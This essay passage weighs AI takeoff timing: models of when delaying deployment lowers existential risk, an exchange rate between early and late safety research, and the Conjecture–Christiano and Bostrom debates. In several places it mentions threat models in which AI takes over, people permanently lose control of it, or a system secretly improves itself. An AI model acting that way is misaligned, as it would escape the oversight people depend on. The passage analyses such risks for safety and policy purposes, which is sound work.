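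People would also better understand what they face if the takeoff started later. Two researchers compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. The later dates allow another eight or eighteen years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions, perhaps with help from AI at about its present level. Analysts have studied some of the possible dangers, such as coups that rely on AI, in depth only in the past few years. And if someone showed that no system of the present kind can be made safe, the discovery would be far more useful five years before the takeoff than during it, when companies would have little time to change course.

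### What a late month buys

| Kind of work | When a month is worth more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing failures people can already measure | Late | Agents can try hundreds of methods |
| Finding failures peculiar to powerful systems | Late, by a wide margin | The systems have to exist first |
| Judging whether a system is safe overall | Unclear | Later evidence is better, but people may not be able to check it all |
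| Theory and new concepts | Roughly equal | Each step waits for the last, unless AI shortens the steps |
| Recruiting and training researchers | Early | The gains compound |
| Regulation | Late, if the takeoff lasts for years | Visible events prompt action, but legislation is slow |
| Public adaptation | Late, if systems change slowly enough | People learn from systems they use |

Ord's guesses suggest how much v, the number of early months that one late month is worth, might vary with the kind of work. They imply a v of ten or more for specific research and about a tenth for recruiting or for finding out what to work on. But he was comparing decades, and recruiting has less time to produce results if only a few years remain.

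Most projects mix work that AI can speed up with work that it can't. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into steps nobody can shorten, and k the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. One late month then does the work of

v = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

early months. The table shows v for some invented values.

| Share that can't be shortened | AI speeds up the rest 3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
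|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 25 percent | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The slow steps soon take up most of the time. In the earlier example of a takeoff that needs only a tenfold increase in effective compute, a late month had to be worth about six early ones. No amount of AI help can achieve that if more than a sixth of the work can't be shortened. The formula leaves out the advantage of better evidence, which would raise v. It also leaves out the help AI gives to people making systems more powerful. Their results are easier to measure than alignment results, so alignment could improve quickly and still fall behind, as Chen and colleagues fear.

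For work that nobody can speed up at all, v is 1 and only the date when the takeoff ends matters. In the 10,000-fold example, early scaling doesn't change that date, so this work loses no time, provided that people can continue it through the upheaval. In the tenfold example, it loses 16 months.

Months within the takeoff also differ in value. Christiano's reasoning suggests that the most valuable ones come near the end, when researchers can study the most dangerous systems, and Bostrom has likewise modelled safety progress as passing through phases. Early scaling may not add months at that stage. In the 10,000-fold example, spending reaches its ceiling in month 24 if developers scale early and in month 44 if they don't. From month 44 onward the two worlds have the same effective compute, about 1,600 times its level at the start of the takeoff, so their last 16 months are identical. All 20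 extra months come earlier in the takeoff, when the systems are stronger than any before them but not yet the ones Christiano most wanted to study.

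## How much safer would one more year make us?

An exchange rate between early and late months gives only their relative value. Their absolute value depends on how much risk an extra year removes, which depends on how fast safety work succeeds. People often confuse the amount of risk a year removes with the amount of extra risk they would accept to have AI a year sooner, which is a question about values.

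A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that people who care mostly about the long-term future should go ahead with AI once another year of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Another participant took this to mean waiting until the total risk was that low, and found the idea intolerable. The commenter replied that the total risk at that point would probably be higher, perhaps more than ten times higher.

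### When waiting stops paying

Let P be the chance that transformative AI causes an existential catastrophe if people deploy it now, meaning that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Suppose safety work lowers P by a proportion s each year. Suppose also that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, cause an existential catastrophe with probability h each year, and that AI removes these dangers if it goes well. Humanity succeeds if it survives the wait and the AI then goes well:

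chance of success = chance of surviving the wait × (1 − P).

Waiting one more year adds about sP to the second factor. It also exposes everyone to the other dangers for another year, which costs about h × (1 − P). So waiting pays as long as sP > h(1 − P), or

P > h / (s + h).

If s is 10 percent, h is 0.1 percent and P is 20 percent, another year removes 2 points of AI risk and adds 0.08 points of risk from waiting. Waiting keeps raising the chance of success until P falls to about 1 percent, which takes roughly 30 years. By then the chance of success has risen from 80 to 96 percent. Most of that gain comes in the first 15 years, which bring the chance to 94 percent.

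The answer is sensitive to both numbers. Each row below starts from a P of 20 percent.

| AI risk falls each year by | Other dangers each year | Removed by the first year | Waiting pays until P is | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 2 points | 1 percent | 30 years |
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 2 points | 9 percent | 8 years |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.2 points | 9 percent | 79 years |
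| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.02 points | 50 percent | none |

The last row shows that a high risk is not by itself a reason to wait. If a year of safety work achieves almost nothing, it makes sense to go ahead even with a 20 percent AI risk, because the other dangers add up faster than the AI risk falls.

An early model on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gives some idea of h. It used the median estimate from a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 points of that coming from advanced AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, h is about 0.16 percent. Getting AI a year sooner would then be worth it only if it raised the AI risk by less than about 0.16 points, or about a thirtieth of the 5-point estimate.

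*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* finds that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is low. It also warns that war or a hardware overhang could increase AI risk. If a year's delay makes AI safer through research but more dangerous through a larger jump afterwards, s is the first effect minus the second. In effect, Altman claims that s is small, or even negative, for years spent holding back.

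### What safety work achieves in a year

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The existing estimates are judgements that economists and forecasters have used in models.

Some of these come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its example is a takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outclasses top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) fits a model to judgements of this kind, which include a 40 percent chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause. On those judgements, one year removes 35 percentage points, or nearly half the risk.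 That is several times the 10 percent annual reduction in the earlier worked example, but this year comes at the most productive stage.

Gan's model also suggests that some of the benefit of a longer takeoff is available without extra time. A company in the model normally uses half its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. If it moves some compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, the same change lowers it to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff.

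In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan lets the company fall up to a year behind schedule. It first puts all its compute into safety research, then goes through the takeoff at the original pace. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so after a year's wait an eighth of the company's chips can do the capability research that used to need half of them, and the spare chips keep working on safety. Catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The growth in compute that others fear as an overhang makes this plan practical, provided that the company sticks to the original pace when it could go faster.

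The plan fails if safety research isn't productive enough. Gan's fitted estimate is that the danger halves every 2.9 months when all compute goes to it. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as this, no plan could keep the risk near 1 percent a month without delaying the takeoff by more than a year.

In these models, danger builds up throughout the takeoff. Some comes from each month a powerful system is running, and some from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. A slower takeoff adds to the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it makes people safer only if safety work reduces the danger by more than the extra time adds. Early safety work is especially valuable because it protects every later step.

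### The view that extra time hardly helps

Some people think that no plausible amount of extra time during the takeoff would make us much safer. One alignment researcher on LessWrong argues that after the first week or so of experimenting with a system, further experiments hardly change the chance of catastrophe. Experiments reveal only the problems that cause visible failures, and the researcher thinks at least one fatal problem will almost certainly be hidden.

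Someone replied that this requires near certainty, because extra time has value if there is any reasonable chance that it would uncover the last fatal problem. They added that AI could do much of the alignment work before the takeoff is far along. The researcher answered that AI will become good enough to do the hard parts of alignment at about the same time as it can take over AI research, and by then the takeoff will be out of control. A further reply was that a leading company could choose to put its AI systems to work on alignment, and that some alignment research may need less compute than a runaway takeoff does.

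The researcher thinks some extra time would help. Building mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems takes years, and in this view it doesn't require advanced AI, because researchers can learn about as much from other things that pursue goals. If that is right, extra months before the takeoff lower the risk a little and extra months during it barely lower it, so early scaling is a bad trade even if each month lost before the takeoff adds a month during it. The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't settle this, because their agents reduced failures that people already knew how to measure.

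### Counting only the people alive today

The timing rule above counts only dangers to humanity as a whole. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers what would be best for people alive now, who may also die of ordinary causes during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill or cure them.

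In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Launching it at once increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

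so a P of up to about 97 percent is acceptable by this standard. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets P fall over time as safety work proceeds. His solution is almost the same as the timing rule, with h at about 2.5 percent a year, because someone with 40 years left on average faces a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. With s at 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile until P falls to about 19 percent. If P starts at 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, compared with 30 years under the earlier rule. The two cases make the same assumptions about AI and differ only in whose deaths count against waiting.

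The table shows some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| AI risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

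A long wait is worthwhile only if the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work goes very fast, it is soon finished, and if it goes very slowly, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years with 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress. It grows to 11.3 years if people value a year of life 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future, and shrinks to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now. If people also value extra years less when they already expect many, the best wait is 8.4 years, and launching then carries a 20.6 percent chance that everyone dies. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier.

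### Speeding up and then pausing

A constant s is unrealistic, and Bostrom's most relevant model for early scaling lets it vary. He divides the wait into the time until someone could deploy AGI and a deliberate pause after that. Like Christiano, he expects researchers to achieve much more once they have the system that matters. In the model, safety work is slow until they have that system, very fast for the next few months, fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out.

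In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI is available, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on. Risk falls by almost half in about the first 16 months of a pause, a drop that would take more than 12 years at the pre-AGI rate.

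The table shows the best launch dates in this scenario, first if AGI arrives after five years whatever anyone does, and then if people can make it arrive sooner. The remaining risks follow from Bostrom's rates.

| Risk if launched now | AGI date fixed: launch after | Remaining risk | AGI date free: launch after | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5.3 years | 2.7 percent | 0.3 years | 3.5 percent |
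| 20 percent | 5.8 years | 9.4 percent | 1.3 years | 10.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.3 years | 20 percent | 1.3 years | 26 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.2 years | 31 percent | 7.2 years | 31 percent |

In Bostrom's model, it is best to get AGI as soon as possible and then pause before deploying it, except when the starting risk is very high. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Altman also argued for speeding up, but on the grounds that it makes the outcome safer. In Bostrom's model, speeding up always leaves the risk higher, and it is worthwhile because fewer people die while they wait. Someone who wanted only to avoid an existential catastrophe would use the five years, unless the other dangers were growing unusually fast.

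His rates also bear on whether early scaling is worthwhile. If each month lowers the remaining risk by some proportion, then v, the number of early months that one late month is worth, is roughly the ratio of the late rate to the early one. In this scenario, v is about 23 for a month in the first stretch after AGI and five or six for a month in the following year. The lower value would make early scaling clearly worthwhile in the earlier example where the takeoff needs a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, since it exchanges 20 early months for 20 late ones. In the tenfold example, where a late month has to be worth about six early ones, early scaling would roughly break even.

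These ratios are generous to early scaling, though. They describe months when researchers already have the finished system and nobody is making it more powerful, while early scaling mostly adds months earlier in the takeoff. They are also Bostrom's assumptions about how safety work goes. His model has no takeoff. AGI becomes available on some date, and the risk doesn't depend on how suddenly it arrived. He mentions a compute overhang only in his list of ways a pause could backfire. The pause also has to be possible, which is doubtful when, as he notes, the leading developers are only months apart.

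In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. It fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. If AGI is five years away and risk falls 10 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. An extra year is therefore valuable partly because people can use it to find out whether they need more time.

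### Objections to Bostrom's figures

Bostrom's person-affecting analysis leaves out future generations, and he says that anyone judging the best timeline overall would have to include them. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be best if they made an existential catastrophe less likely, because so many future lives depend on avoiding one. The newer analysis doesn't refute that argument, since it doesn't count those lives, and Bostrom says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

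One reader coded the simplest model and tried a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year. The best choice was to launch when the risk was still 32 percent, although waiting a few more decades would have brought it close to zero. The same reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows P to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 32 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 32 percent of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. If the gamble is even worse because it might also end all future generations, it is hard to see it as the best choice.

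Another reader pointed out that most of the tables assume people won't find a way to extend life much without superintelligence. Bostrom did test the opposite extreme, in which death rates fall to his post-AGI level as soon as AGI is available. The best pause in the scenario above, with a starting risk of 50 percent, then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he didn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and even a moderate chance of one would favour waiting.

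The constant death rate also makes waiting look worse than it is. A one in 40 chance means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, but only slowly. With h at 0.8 percent and the simplest model's other assumptions unchanged, someone who starts at 20 percent risk with 10 percent progress should wait about ten years instead of eight months.

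### What risk would people accept for a year sooner?

We can measure how much people value a year by how much extra risk they would accept to have AI one year earlier. Most of the published figures come from comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where a few people have tried to quantify their own values or guess at other people's.

| Whose view | Extra risk accepted for one year sooner |
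|---|---|
| A LessWrong commenter, counting only the benefits of having AI a year sooner | 0.002 points |
| Another LessWrong commenter's guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 points |
| An Effective Altruism Forum commenter's estimate for people who care mostly about the long-term future | 0.01 to 0.1 points |
| The first LessWrong commenter, after allowing for what could go wrong during a delay | 0.1 points |
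| The Forum commenter's estimate for people who care about present lives, with diminishing returns | 1 point |
| Implied by Bostrom's simplest model, if risk falls 10 percent a year | 2 points |

Much of the thousandfold spread comes from disagreement about whose lives count. If AI would save everyone now dying, about 0.8 percent of the people alive would die because of a one-year delay. Someone who cares only about people alive now, and weighs each death equally, should accept up to about 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid that delay. Someone who also counts future generations should accept far less, because they would see extinction as a far greater loss. One participant in the Forum exchange suspected that many effective altruists would let 90 percent of people die, of old age for example, to make an AI catastrophe one percentage point less likely, and called that view naive.

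The LessWrong commenter's two figures differ because of what could go wrong during the delay. The larger one assumes that at least the United States is already taking strong action and delaying AI for many years. The commenter put the chance of an outside shock that would leave AI in less careful hands at around 1 percent a year. If such a shock raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each year of delay would add 0.1 points on average, which is the commenter's threshold. Without shocks, the threshold would be a fiftieth as high.

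The starting point may also matter. People might refuse to bring AI forward by a year if that added 0.1 points of risk, yet also refuse to delay it by a year to remove the same 0.1 points. One participant thought governments would never knowingly accept such a risk, and another replied that they already live with large nuclear risks that they could reduce by giving something up. It is also unclear whether ordinary people would want what Bostrom's model assumes. The Forum commenter thought that most people don't care very much about life extension but care a great deal about avoiding the collapse of society, so they put the typical person's threshold at no more than ten times the long-term one, and perhaps three times. They added that some people might never want AI built if nobody could reduce the risk below 20 percent.

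*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) asks whether to build transformative AI at all and how much to spend on making it safe. In the good outcome, AI serves human interests and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware improves. In the bad outcomes, AI takes over and humans die out, either at once or later. Growiec and Prettner find that even a low chance of the bad outcomes justifies spending heavily on safety. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to build the technology.

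The economists differ so much from Bostrom partly because they limit how good life can become. If life without AI is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and the best AI future is worth u, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/u. Bostrom compares 1,400 years of life with 40, so u is 35 and the highest acceptable risk is 97 percent. If life could get only 20 percent better, however rich people became, u would be 1.2 and the highest acceptable risk would be 17 percent. According to Growiec and Prettner, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at roughly 10 to 25 percent. Without a limit, the economists' result can reverse, but their planner would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

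These differences in values may matter less for present decisions than the spread of thresholds suggests. If the risk is 20 percent and an extra year cuts it by a tenth, that year removes 2 percentage points, more than every threshold in the table except Bostrom's. In another online discussion, someone considered a rule of slowing AI down only if each year of delay removes more than 1 point of extinction risk. They thought even this rule would probably justify delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years, with people meanwhile using controlled systems no more capable than top human experts. They gave about a 7 percent chance that the world would come close to doing as much as the rule requires.

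## Why do others prefer longer timelines, even with a faster takeoff?

People who would rather have a late, fast takeoff than an early, slow one still think a fast takeoff is risky, and most of them would slow it if they could. They object to giving up years of preparation for a slower takeoff, partly because they doubt that doing so would slow it.

### A certain cost and an uncertain benefit

A company that raises its training budget brings powerful AI closer, but whether it also slows the takeoff depends on facts about the technology that nobody knows yet, such as how much AI will speed up AI research. A commenter made this point to Hadshar and Lintz, saying that OpenAI can't just choose a slow takeoff. One of the two agreed, and thought that companies probably control timelines more directly than takeoff speed.

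Scaling language models might not make takeoff any smoother if superintelligence comes from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes expects it to come from what he calls "brain-like AGI", which is very different from today's language models. If he is right, years of work on larger language models would not reduce the potential for a sudden jump in brain-like AGI, and the chips that companies had bought in the meantime would be available to run it. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

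The two imagined worlds from the discussion of Hadshar and Lintz's post show how much depends on these doubts. Let p be the probability of the overhang world, G the points of survival that acceleration gains there, and C the points it loses in the hard world, where takeoff is fast anyway. Acceleration is the better choice when

p × G > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + G).

The commenter's guesses put C at 1 and G at 45. The table shows how high p must be for those and other values.

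| Loss if takeoff is fast anyway | Overhang world gains 45 points | Gains 20 points | Gains 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 percent | 5 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 points | 18 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 30 points | 40 percent | 60 percent | 86 percent |

Opponents of early scaling can dispute both numbers. Someone who thinks ten more years of preparation would make survival much more likely in the hard world belongs in the bottom row. The gain could also be smaller than 45 points, because early scaling might remove only part of the overhang. Someone who accepts both criticisms should accelerate only if they are nearly sure they live in the overhang world.

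### Conjecture's exchange with Christiano

Conjecture, an AI safety company based in London, directly disputed the overhang argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The company started from the premise that anyone who sees more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI should treat faster public progress as plainly bad, unless the case for an exception is overwhelming.

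Conjecture mainly criticised Christiano's defence of human feedback research. He had argued that others would soon have done the same work, and that holding it back would have created an overhang. Conjecture replied that so few people work at the frontier that a useful idea can go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, companies trained their models to reason this way, and the models became more capable.

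In Conjecture's view, nobody can remove an overhang without also discovering new capabilities. A technique that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, and developers have no theory to predict which it will be. Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof because capability research attracts money and prestige, and any one group can push ahead without the others' consent.

Christiano disputed the history. He thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines, because companies had already discussed chain-of-thought prompting many times and it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

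Conjecture drew a curve on which a small push early in an exponential brings catastrophe much closer. In the LessWrong comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" push on the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. If capabilities grow exponentially, a push that puts the field one month ahead brings every later milestone one month closer, and compounding does not make that shift any larger. The same is true of any curve where the rate of progress depends only on the capability already reached.

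One of the post's writers answered with an example. A discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment now, growing at 20 percent a year, is worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. That is true, but it doesn't show that the lead grows. Suppose the whole field spends $20 billion and also grows at 20 percent a year. The extra $2 billion puts the field about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Ten years later, the extra would be about $12 billion and the rest of the field's spending $124 billion, so the field would still be about six months ahead.

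Compounding would matter if a discovery made the field grow faster, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would soon have had the same effect, most of that money came only months early.

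#### Christiano's estimate for safety research

Christiano asked Conjecture to put numbers on its claims and offered some of his own. He was considering a narrow question, whether safety researchers should avoid projects that might also make AI more capable. His estimate multiplies three quantities:

harm from faster progress ÷ benefit of the safety work = A × B × C.

One estimate of the harm safety researchers do by speeding up capabilities, relative to the benefit of their safety research, is the product of three numbers. The first is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, estimated at 1 to 10 percent. The second is how much they speed up capabilities compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly, with a guess of 10 percent. The third is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by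 a month, set at 10. The harm then comes to between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit.

He thought the true figure was nearer 1 percent, because capability research accounts for less than 30 percent of what shortens timelines. The rest comes from sources such as better chips, experience with products and newly trained people. Also, if safety researchers gave up 30 percent of their possible projects to avoid risky topics, they would lose much more than 30 percent of their output, because they would crowd into the topics that remained.

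Christiano knew that many people in the field had far higher estimates of B than his. If B is 1, safety research speeds up capabilities as much as capability research does, and the harm is 10 to 100 percent of the benefit. If B is 10, the harm is one to ten times the benefit, and safety researchers should choose their projects very differently.

The estimate doesn't justify a company scaling up on purpose to remove an overhang, which Christiano treated as a separate and much bigger question. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year. If a late year is worth two early ones, the gain and loss cancel out. A late year could be worth more, since he thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the danger.

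Christiano nevertheless concluded that faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change at GPT-2. He also thought that OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety on balance. He judged Anthropic's plan more favourably, because it speeds up progress less and has a more credible claim to being safer than its rivals, but he wouldn't pursue it himself. In 2023 he and Conjecture agreed that more speed was probably harmful, but disagreed about how harmful. He added that he might well change his mind if it turned out that good safety work couldn't begin until there were dangerous systems to study.

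Conjecture also argued that scaling up general language models was a historical accident that GPT-2 and GPT-3 started, and that researchers might otherwise have pursued safer methods, such as splitting problems among smaller models. If so, early scaling also helped make general language models the technology whose takeoff people now worry about.

Another participant described a case where closing an overhang would be clearly good. A hypothetical button instantly does half of the research remaining before AGI, then stops all research for as long as that half would have taken. This would let people study the next systems earlier without changing when AGI arrives. Real scaling has no such pause, and it also attracts investment and new ideas that make AGI arrive sooner. The participant concluded that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good. Shah asked for an argument for this and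 didn't think a higher burden of proof could replace one.

### If alignment is very hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, expect anything like present methods to fail to align superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a method has to work the first time on a system able to kill everyone, and that tests on weaker systems are a poor guide because those systems never had the opportunity to do so. A few more months of gradual progress would give researchers more experience with weaker systems but would not narrow the gap between those systems and one that could kill everyone.

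Soares also proposed the toy model in which some alignment work comes in 25-year pieces. Christiano rejected the idea that alignment progress has to happen in sequence while capability progress doesn't, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it.

Christiano had a similar disagreement with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 percent of total AI investment, depending on how severe the risk looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. More importantly, Alfour doubted whether money and time would produce useful research at all, because researchers get too little feedback to know when they are making progress. On that view, most of the late increase in effort that makes takeoff months so valuable to Christiano would be wasted.

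An advocate of early scaling can answer that if alignment is this hard, a few extra years beforehand won't save anyone either.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conclusion because they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and early years give governments time to reach an agreement. In 2025, MIRI researchers compared several courses, including a race led by the United States government, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one, in which countries build the ability to shut down dangerous AI work and then halt it. If more early time raised the chance of a lasting halt by 10 percentage points, accelerating in the hard world would lose about 10 points instead of 1. Acceleration would then be justified only if the overhang world had a probability of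 at least 18 percent, instead of 2.

### Alexander on "burning timeline"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Altman in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He compared Altman's post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Even a harmless chatbot shortens timelines, he argued, because it speeds up the research that leads to dangerous systems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

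He also thought that Altman's reasons for gradual change supported a different policy. If the aim is to let people adapt, a company should release one system, then wait until society has adjusted and researchers have learned what they can before releasing the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

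Alexander then guessed at the fuller reasoning. One possibility was that careful companies have a lead of perhaps two years over careless ones and can use it up only once. They would learn more by slowing down just before dangerous AI arrives than by slowing down now. Another was that a frightening accident might provoke a serious public response, which would help much more with five years left than with five months.

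His version of the overhang argument was more about software than spending. If researchers find the best algorithms early, a system somewhat smarter than people can't improve itself much without far more hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, such a system may find those algorithms itself and improve rapidly without anyone noticing.

The plan is worthwhile, he wrote, if giving up time now gains time later, if a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and if everyone involved behaves well when the moment comes. He doubted all three. DeepMind had believed it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI's own lead in language models lasted only months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Alignment researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing systems, and one said the case for acceleration had made sense five years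 earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also relied on companies giving up profitable products at the most competitive moment.

If each condition independently has a 60 percent chance of being met, all three hold about 22 percent of the time, and the expected gain in the overhang world shrinks from 45 points to about 10. If acceleration also means a 10-point loss in the other world, it is justified only if the overhang world is at least about as likely as the other, and that is before counting any harm done when the plan fails.

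His evidence about leads is weaker against the overhang argument than against the race argument. Early scaling can smooth the takeoff even if no company stays ahead, because companies that advance together all get closer to the limit of what they can spend.

The condition about good behaviour looked less fanciful by 2026, at least judging by what people at the companies were prepared to say. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Alexander complained in *Open Thread 427* (2026) that the public debate had barely moved beyond the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. If rivals stop too, a careful company doesn't give up its lead by slowing down early.

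### Grace's case for slowing down

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued that people who feared extinction from AI had given surprisingly little thought to the most obvious response, slowing it down, before dismissing it as too difficult. She noted that people have often held back from technologies that looked valuable or powerful, including human cloning, geoengineering and early recombinant DNA research, on which biologists placed their own moratorium.

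Grace also doubted that AI is an arms race in the usual sense. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is safer than the loser. But if the winner's AI system is likely to kill everyone, including the winner, a developer who understands this has much less reason to hurry. Developers disagree about the danger, though, and a company that thinks the risk is 2 percent will race against one that thinks it is 50 percent. Grace saw that as a reason to persuade people, which takes time.

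Critics can say that her examples are too easy, since few companies expected to earn fortunes from cloning people. Developers can also store up chips and ideas during a slowdown, so a badly designed one might end in a sudden jump in capabilities. But at the time, her side had argued its case in far more detail. In the Conjecture discussion, Shah wrote that nothing comparable to her essay existed in favour of advancing capabilities. He could think of only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. Hadshar and Lintz wrote their account later that year.

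### Wanting both a later start and a slower takeoff

Many people in this debate reject the choice between longer timelines and a smoother takeoff. Christiano himself wrote in 2023 that people who care about existential safety should want the deployment of AI to be "slower and smoother". Hadshar and Lintz agreed that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be best if it were achievable.

The most detailed proposal for lengthening timelines is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), described it as a wish list rather than another prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or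 so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies in several countries would keep scaling, but more slowly, and each government could verify the slowdown.

This plan would add about nine years to the takeoff without giving up any time beforehand. Researchers would also have capable systems to work with during those years, because the treaty would let research on aligning and controlling AI continue (*A short summary of AI 2040*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that the present course doesn't allow enough. In the interview notes *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he calls the plan the least bad one he knows. He thinks world output might double every year even during the slowdown.

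Others want a slower pace without such a detailed plan. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) argues that slowing AI progress is much more sensible than stopping it. One commenter on the post would rather wait until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful existing systems, because at a steady rate AI would keep advancing whether or not people could make sense of it. The pace would then depend on how quickly people come to understand the systems, and nobody would have to set a date in advance.

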